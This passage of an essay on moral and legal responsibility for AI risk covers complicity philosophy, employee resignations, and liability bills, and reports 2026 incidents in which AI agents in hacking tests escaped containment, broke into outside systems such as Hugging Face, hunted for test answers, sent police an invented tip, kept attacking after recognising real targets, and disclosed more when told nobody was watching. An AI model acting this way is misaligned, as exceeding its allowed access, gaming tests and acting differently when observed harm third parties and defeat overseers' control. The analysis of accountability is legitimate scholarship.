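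Jonathan Glover took results more seriously than Williams did. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, when each of the hundred villagers has a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit took one villager's lunch, each would plainly have harmed somebody. Instead, each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but they all go hungry. Glover held that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

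By the same reasoning, a very small share of an enormous harm can still be serious. If the hypothetical firm that adds one percentage point to the risk had 5,567 employees, the figure for Anthropic in the count of the letter's signers, an equal share for each would be about 14,000 expected deaths. An equal split is crude, since a cook contributes less than the head of research, but few people would consider 14,000 deaths negligible.

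If another bandit is waiting to replace any who drops out, the villagers lose the bean anyway. Someone who cares only about results should therefore count the difference between the person who leaves and the replacement. If the replacement is 95% as productive, leaving prevents 5% of that share, or about 700 expected deaths. Glover also counted side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. In Coxon's case, these were probably much larger than the effect of losing his labor. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

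Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge each person's act only by the difference it makes on its own. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. On his view, the people who together harm the victim are the smallest group such that he would not have been harmed if they had all acted differently.

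If several companies are each capable of causing the same catastrophe, none can escape blame by pointing to the others. Otherwise every company could use the same excuse, and eight billion people would have died without anyone having done wrong. But Parfit's view does not clearly require one company to stop alone. When he discussed groups that could do good together, he concluded that each member ought to do their part if they believe that enough others will. A developer that says it would stop if its rivals did should therefore be willing to say how many would have to stop and what proof it would accept.

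### Who is complicit, and how much?

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that comes from contributing to what others do. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz began with the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand Allied aircraft took part, and the firestorm would have destroyed the city even if any one of them had been absent. If each crewman were responsible only for the difference he made, none of them would be responsible for the destruction.

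Kutz argued that people are accountable for the harm they do together when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference each one makes. His account applies to a person if there is a joint project, the person intends to do a part in it, and the project does wrong or causes harm. The crewman only has to intend to do his job in the raid, even if he doesn't want civilians to die. Likewise, nobody at an AI company wants human extinction, but its employees intend to help build more capable models, and many know the risk.

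This reasoning applies less well between companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI share no project and are trying to beat each other. Parfit's account fits the rivals better because it does not require the members of a group to share an intention.

Kutz explains why a replaceable person can be complicit, but a bomber's navigator and the general who chose the target are surely not equally to blame. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade contributions. Roughly, they multiply the badness of the main wrong by the person's responsibility for contributing and by the weight of the contribution, then add something if the person shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. Weight depends on such things as how essential the contribution was, how close it was to the harm, and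 whether it could be reversed. Someone may be complicit and still be doing the right thing on balance. Lepora and Goodin's examples include aid workers who fed Rwandan refugees in 1994 in camps controlled by men who had organized the genocide.

All of this assumes that building advanced AI is an unjustified risk, because nobody is complicit in wrongdoing if the risk is justified.

A chief executive is near the top of every scale. He knows the risk, helps to choose the plan and can cancel a training run. Competition limits his freedom, but Anthropic told its investors that it might withhold a model for safety reasons, so its leaders evidently think they have a choice. He also can't argue that he is replaceable, because his case for taking part is that a company run by somebody else would be more dangerous.

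A **capabilities engineer**, which was Coxon's job, makes models more powerful and so contributes directly to the danger, but decides much less. Most such engineers are replaceable, which lowers their degree of responsibility on Lepora and Goodin's account but makes no difference on Kutz's. Their knowledge also varies. Coxon told TIME that many people at OpenAI were there only for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. Not having thought about the stakes is a poor excuse when the chief executive has discussed them in public. Coxon said that he "definitely" regretted his own work, although the world had looked very different three years earlier.

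The safety researcher is the hardest to judge. Marks wants development to slow down and works on reducing the risk, so he does not share the aim of racing. But safety work can speed up the race. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A respected safety team also helps a company recruit and reassure governments. Research that the company publishes for its rivals to use is easier to defend than research that mainly helps it release its next model sooner.

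Investors are less directly involved, and their contributions differ. People who bought new shares in November gave Anthropic money to spend on training, while those who bought from another shareholder a week later gave it none. Someone who holds the shares through a pension fund hardly chose to contribute. A venture capitalist who put in billions early on could have demanded safety conditions, and is more complicit for not having tried. Coxon owns shares in OpenAI, so he is a small investor in a company he accuses of gambling with people's lives.

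### Many hands

In an organization this large, everyone may have contributed to a disaster while nobody seems responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. At an AI company, one team trains a model, another teaches it to follow instructions, a third tests it, and an executive approves the release after reading a summary of the tests. If the model later helps someone start a pandemic, each of them can truthfully say that the others' actions were also necessary.

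Thompson preferred to assign blame by asking what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, since leaders often know less than their subordinates about what went wrong. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, since the people with the most control can hide among the rest if everyone is equally guilty. He did not think an official was excused just because somebody else would have done the same thing.

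Thompson's questions are mostly useful after a disaster. An AI company also has to decide in advance who must act on a bad test result, and give that person the power to stop a release, because a safety lead who can only advise has very little responsibility.

### Duties to refuse, report or resign

Role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, can also guide an individual employee. Engineering has the clearest rules. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires members to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers lives, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

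AI researchers need no license, and no professional body can expel them. They are also used to very different standards from bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, according to If Anyone Builds It. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would have to refuse to approve it, and could not defend approving it by saying a competitor's bridge would be worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, who have more reason to care who builds the technology. A competitor's bridge endangers only the people who cross it, but a competitor's AI might kill everyone, including the researcher who refused to build it.

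The duty to refuse is clearest for a specific act, such as removing a safeguard or hiding a test result. The duty to report applies when an employee knows something that people outside the team need to know, and reporting does the public no harm even if the employee is wrong about the danger. As with TEPCO's unreported estimate, a report only helps if someone who receives it can act on it.

Employees need protection to raise concerns about risks. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier developers asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

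None of these protections quite fits Coxon's case. He objected to the company's strategy, which its leaders had described openly and his colleagues debated. He had no hidden test result or broken rule to report, and a reporting channel is little use for a complaint about something everyone already knows. Coxon had already argued against the strategy. He could keep arguing, do other work or leave.

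Employees probably have no general duty to resign from a company that takes part in the race. Such a duty would apply to Marks as much as to an engineer who makes models more powerful, even though the two do different work. A duty to resign is more plausible when a person's own job mainly adds to a risk they believe is unjustified and objecting has achieved nothing, which is how Coxon saw his position.

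### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Coxon had a famous predecessor in the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the Manhattan Project early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. This was the argument from a less scrupulous rival, and no AI company today has a rival as bad as Nazi Germany. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left on Christmas Eve. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, who heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

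Rotblat explained his resignation in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Some of the scientists who stayed told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The project had begun as a race against Germany but continued almost unchanged after that race was over.

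Rotblat accepted the argument that a worse rival would build the technology, but only while such a rival existed. Coxon rejects the argument even though AI companies still have rivals. Rotblat is therefore the better test for people who stay at those companies, because facts could overturn his reason for taking part, and he left when they did. An executive who says that the company builds AI only because of less careful competitors should be able to name the evidence that would make it stop, such as a treaty that inspectors could verify. If the executive can't name any, the competitors are probably not the real reason.

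His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. He had left in silence, and other physicists could do his work. His influence came afterwards, through decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### If the careful people leave

The usual reply to Coxon is that if everyone worried about AI resigned, only people who aren't worried would be left. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organization. They are also the ones who would have complained most effectively, so the organization gets worse faster.

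The departures from OpenAI partly fit this pattern. Anthropic's founders left in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned because he thought the company was putting products before safety. According to TIME, he moved to Anthropic, and in August Sam Altman said OpenAI would commit at least 20% of its computing power to safety. Leike may have done more for safety at OpenAI by leaving than by staying, but Altman's promise is weak evidence of this, because OpenAI had already dedicated 20% to his team's problem and Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

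The reply is strongest for safety researchers and people with real power over decisions. It is much weaker for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose departure costs the company some of its ability to build dangerous models as well as a critic. It also depends on those who stay using their influence. Someone who disagrees with the company's direction but keeps quiet and trains the next model does no more to restrain the company than an enthusiast would.

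Hirschman noticed a trap for people who stay in an organization to prevent something worse. As the organization becomes more dangerous, they have more reason to leave, but having a decent person inside also seems more important. An employee can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make them resign, preferably in writing and with a colleague who can remind them of it.

Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". They would have more power if they called for those conditions together. A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but Anthropic could not quickly replace the 546 employees who signed the July letter, and employees of its rivals signed too. So far the signers have used that power only to petition the government.

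## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and who answers for it

The employees' letter of July 28 came out a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's computers. By October, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too. The models involved were AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at these companies told the agents to attack a real target. A developer in this position can blame the AI or, once customers are using the model, a customer.

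### What happened and how late the public heard

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to block their internet access. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they took a limited amount of private data and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. None of this improved their scores. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

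Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. But in late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

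Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, the first in April. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

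Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It largely withdrew that description on September 9, after finding a fourth break-in, from January, and concluding that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It also attributed "recklessness" to the models.

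Anthropic disclosed further incidents on October 9, some of them on US government websites, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, dated July 18, about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in or buying anything but did not mention filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests.

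Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Developer, operator or user

In most of these tests the developer built the model, ran it and set its task, so there were few others to blame. Responsibility was more mixed in an August case, because Anthropic had trained the model but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took unauthorized actions online.

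Everyday use of agents will divide responsibility further. Suppose a debt collection firm rents an agent built on a frontier model, and an employee asks it to find the current addresses of 200 debtors. The agent breaks into a phone company's customer database to get them. The employee only asked for addresses, the firm rented a product that thousands of others use, and the developer has never heard of the phone company.

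*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that American courts have few precedents for cases in which an AI agent breaks into an outside system. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, objects in its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) that developers use contracts to shift liability onto the businesses they supply, which can rarely test or fix the underlying model. Such a contract does not bind the company whose systems were broken into, because that company never signed it. But if the company can sue only the business that used the agent, it may win a judgment against a firm that cannot pay.

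One way to divide the responsibility is by who controlled what. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* describes an earlier Senate proposal that would make a firm liable for an AI system it deploys if the firm substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The debt collector did neither, so the phone company would have to seek damages from the developer. That seems right if the break-in surprised the debt collector, but too lenient on the firm if the agent had done the same thing last month and the firm kept using it.

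### Obstacles in existing law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, even if they intend no damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that he meant to spread harmlessly between computers, but it crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had meant to get into the machines, whether or not he meant to damage them. But nobody at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's computers, and the debt collector's employee did not mean to get into the phone company's.

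Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). This worry is fair for criminal law but too pessimistic for civil law, where a negligence claim does not require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used against AI companies (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

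To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. People who create a risk of physical injury usually owe that duty to anyone they might hurt, but many courts are reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. The victims in 2026 mostly had credentials stolen or data exposed and had to pay for the cleanup. So the law may be least useful after small incidents, when it would be best to correct a careless developer.

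If the developer owed the victim a duty of care, the victim must also show that the developer took too little care. Anthropic has made this easier by listing what could have prevented its incidents, including checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the tests as they ran. Neither sounds expensive, so skipping them is hard to defend under Learned Hand's test.

A victim can avoid some of this work by suing under product liability law, where the test is whether a product was defective. The Future of Life Institute says courts are unsure whether AI models are products, though UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let such a claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. However, product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage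 at Hugging Face.

Causation may be the hardest thing for an outsider to prove. A company that has not noticed a break-in cannot sue over it, and one that has noticed may not know whose agent did it. The developer holds the records, and even with full access to them, Anthropic misread its own incidents at first because it relied on what Claude had written about its beliefs. The victim must then show that a particular precaution would have prevented the break-in. In July, Anthropic thought a clearer statement of which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from using the internet. When it later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often if there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack. Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence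 was unambiguous. A missing warning might therefore be a cause of some break-ins but not others.

The last difficulty is that someone else may have acted between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the hearing about an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. The attacker is guilty, and the developer will say that the attacker's choice broke the causal link between its own conduct and the harm. American courts accept that argument if the crime was unforeseeable, but they usually reject it if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord leaves a building's front door unlocked and a burglar walks in. A developer that knows its model can hack and that people will try to misuse it is in much the same position as the landlord.

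### The defense that the AI acted on its own

A developer could make the same argument about the model itself. OpenAI wrote that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true and important for understanding the danger, but whether it relieves OpenAI of responsibility is a separate question.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the most serious version of this defense in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns and changes its own behavior, its makers may lose that control, and then nobody is responsible for the result. The argument fits the incidents in one respect, because Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

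But a developer who can't predict what an agent will do usually knows that, and can keep the agent contained until the developer understands it better. Not knowing which system the agent would attack doesn't excuse letting it out. The developers also shaped the behavior they failed to predict. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the conduct behind the break-in.

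There is only poor evidence that the model is a responsible agent, able to answer for itself as Gardner requires. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about possible harm, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its replies. Even if the model could answer for itself, the developer would still have to answer too, just as an employer pays for the damage its drivers do on the job even though they are responsible adults.

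A Canadian tribunal and California's legislature have both rejected the defense that an AI acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travelers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that stops developers and users from defending a lawsuit by saying the AI acted autonomously. Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation* lists defenses they can still raise, including that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that they took ordinary care.

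"The AI acted on its own" is a good defense for someone accused of ordering a break-in. It doesn't excuse someone accused of running an agent carelessly, because the possibility that it would act on its own was the reason to be careful. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend a similar view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI systems have no intentions for a court to examine, the law should hold the people who build and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care.

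### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely mostly on liability to make AI safe, where others would rely on regulators. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Donald Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

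On September 29, several AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". One of them makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Courts will not enforce the commitments, but a company that signed them can hardly claim later that someone else was responsible for containing its agents.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems. The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said the same day that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility", but did not specify a penalty.

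Liability has advantages over detailed rules. A regulator would have to guess which precautions will matter in two years, whereas a developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find out. But this works only if the developer expects to pay. A federal prosecutor who took up Trump's suggestion would face the problem of intent, and Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed it a duty. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego also complained that companies had no obligation to report rogue models, although the task force later spoke as though they did. An administration that prefers lawsuits to regulation therefore has good reason to want clearer liability laws.

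### The Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Two proposals from October would supply some of that clarity. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would amend the hacking law to impose civil and criminal penalties on both operators and developers of AI agents. According to 葉, a firm or person operating an agent would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

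This would largely remove the problem of intent. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a case under the bill would depend on whether its containment was reasonable. In the debt collection example, the firm would probably avoid liability unless it had reason to expect a break-in, and the developer would have to defend its safeguards. The bill's criminal provisions are its weak point, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and criminal courts usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness before they send anyone to prison.

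Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. It would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, meaning they would be responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, but it would still have to prove which developer's agents caused its losses.

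An obvious drawback of strict liability is that a very careful developer would pay as much as a careless one after the same accident. Its defenders reply that the careful developer will have fewer accidents. Ohm takes a middle position. He would apply strict liability to developers and deployers only for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyberattack, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. None of the known incidents of 2026 would meet that threshold.

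Neither proposal is law. Trahan has published hers as a discussion draft for comment. LaCasse writes that Hawley and Murphy announced plans to introduce theirs, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have introduced it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Other senators would go further and let the government block dangerous models.

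### Moral luck

The malicious software that Claude published could have run on anyone's computer. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new software to check it for malware. If a hospital had installed the software instead, and Claude had gone on to disable something patients needed, Anthropic would have made the same mistake of connecting the test to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

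This is the puzzle of the two drunk drivers again, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named in a pair of 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel pointed out that luck in results is only one kind. Another is luck in circumstances, since many people who would have behaved badly under a dictatorship never had to live under one. Similarly, a company may have been as careless as Anthropic but never used a test with a faulty connection. Nagel also counted luck in a person's character and in the causes that act on them. He thought that if we set aside everything due to luck, hardly anything remains to judge, and he did not claim to have a solution.

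Williams was more willing to let luck count. He described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he felt no such regret. Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Whether the choice was justified depends partly on whether he becomes a great painter, which he cannot know when he leaves. A developer who risks a catastrophe in the hope of curing most diseases makes a similar bet, but one that puts everyone else's families at risk. Even if the painter succeeded, Williams did not think his family would be obliged to forgive him.

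Anthropic has produced unusually direct evidence of the role of luck in one incident. Its internal research model broke into a company's systems and stopped after identifying them as real. In July, Anthropic offered this as a reason for cautious optimism. It then reran the model from points in the same transcript, and most of the time the model kept attacking. In September, Anthropic wrote that the model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". A developer can run some of the other ways an incident might have gone, whereas philosophers discussing a drunk driver can only imagine them. The correction also counts in Anthropic's favor under the coherence test, because a company that takes credit for good luck cannot consistently deny responsibility for bad luck.

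The case for judging developers by their conduct alone is strongest when the worst result is very unlikely. If two developers make the same mistake and only the one whose agent harms a hospital is punished, most careless developers will go unpunished, and they may conclude that they were careful. If the worst result is extinction, judging by results could never hold anyone responsible for it, because nobody would be left to judge.

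There are still good reasons for responsibility to depend on results. When a hospital is hit, someone has to bear the loss, and it is fairer for the company that took the risk to bear it than the patients. The legal scholar Tony Honoré argued in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) that because people who take risks benefit from good luck, it is fair to ask them to pay for bad luck. This applies well to AI companies, which expect to keep the profits from discoveries they could not have predicted. Punishing every careless act as though the worst had happened would also be unbearable, since most drivers have glanced at a phone while driving.

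It is sensible to blame developers for their conduct and base the compensation they owe on the harm that results. Anthropic and a less lucky company with the same faulty test would then be equally to blame but owe very different sums. This approach fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would have courts raise damages after small accidents.

### After a near miss

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) points out that researchers had warned of such incidents for years. A developer's claim that nobody could foresee an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a third party would therefore have been weak even before July 2026. It is untenable now that this has happened, in an incident OpenAI itself called a "warning shot" for the whole world.

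Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed ended in a break-in, a rough rate of one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran all the same tests again without fixing anything would have a better than 99% chance of at least one more break-in. Four of the six runs hit the same company in the same test, and counting them as a single incident lowers the chance to about 95%. A developer who calls a break-in unlikely therefore has to say whether that means in one run or in a year's worth of runs.

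How much these incidents matter to a developer's liability depends on the kind of accident that follows. American negligence law generally asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that happened, not how bad it would be. If an agent breaks into a hospital next year and patients die, it will be a weak defense that earlier agents had only stolen passwords. Hawley used a crashed emergency room as his example at the September hearing. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a developer could foresee a model helping someone start a pandemic. The Japanese judges wanted evidence that a wave would reach a particular plant, and a court that took the same approach would want evidence about pandemics.

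Near misses can also make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of a space mission who had made several poor decisions. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and much lower when the mission failed. NASA managers had made the same mistake before the *Challenger* disaster. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and they took the safe landings as a sign that the seals were good enough.

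Negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so not looking for near misses may not protect a developer, even though any it finds could be used against it later. Since July 21, 2026, any developer that tests its models' hacking skills has had a good reason to check which systems those models have accessed. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement, and it missed the fourth on its first attempt.

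## Illinois SB 3444 and a strict liability bill: opposite rules for the same catastrophe

The CLAIM Act, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would make developers pay for all the harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care. Eight months earlier, an Illinois state senator had proposed nearly the reverse. Under his bill, SB 3444, a developer whose carelessness led to a hundred deaths could owe the families nothing if it had published its safety plans and followed them. The two bills differ most over how much it should matter that nobody intended the harm.

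### What SB 3444 would do

Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on February 4. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing power. "Critical harm" means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that such a model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also come about either because someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

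This definition has an odd gap. A developer could claim immunity if a terrorist used its model to make nerve gas, but probably not if a hacker used the same model to shut down a power grid and 100 hospital patients died, because a human directed the attack and used none of the listed weapons.

To qualify for immunity, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report at release that summarizes its test results. The protocol must describe how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms, which results it would consider dangerous, and what it does to reduce the risk. But the developer sets its own danger thresholds and only has to give an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model reaches them. It must state whether outsiders assess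 its models, but outside assessment isn't required. A company could therefore write an undemanding protocol, follow it, and still qualify for immunity.

A developer that has written a similar protocol also counts as having met the conditions if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or signs an agreement that lets a US agency evaluate its models. Read literally, this excuses the developer from showing that it followed its own protocol. A developer can also skip the documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it has already evaluated.

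The recklessness condition matters most for developers who consider a catastrophe unlikely. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a developer who honestly but carelessly believed that nothing would go wrong has a defense under SB 3444 that ordinary negligence law does not offer.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI had said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when a company does something highly dangerous, the law typically ignores its state of mind, and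 that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard.

OpenAI changed its position within a month. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a report from the newsletter Transformer on written testimony to the Illinois Senate by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer. "We do not support the liability safe harbor", she wrote. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been "silent" on the immunity provision.

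It is hard to accept that OpenAI supported the bill for its transparency rules while taking no view on immunity, because the bill contains very little apart from the immunity. The requirements to publish a protocol and provide a report apply only to developers that want protection from lawsuits. Still, OpenAI corrected its position publicly, and Anthropic gave up little by opposing the bill, since experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass.

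The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last deadline it had set for the bill to advance (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then both companies supported a different bill, SB 315, which lawmakers had negotiated with them (Moore, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July (Dougherty, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire outside auditors. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives private individuals no right to sue. Someone injured in a catastrophe in Illinois would still have to rely mainly on the older law of negligence and defective products.

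### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a template bill that any state legislature could adopt. It would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

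Under the strict liability bill, the developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, even if the model acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for lawmakers, argues that requiring proof of negligence places an "impossible burden" on victims, because the evidence about design, training and safety is inside the developers' labs. Businesses that use the model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them for negligence.

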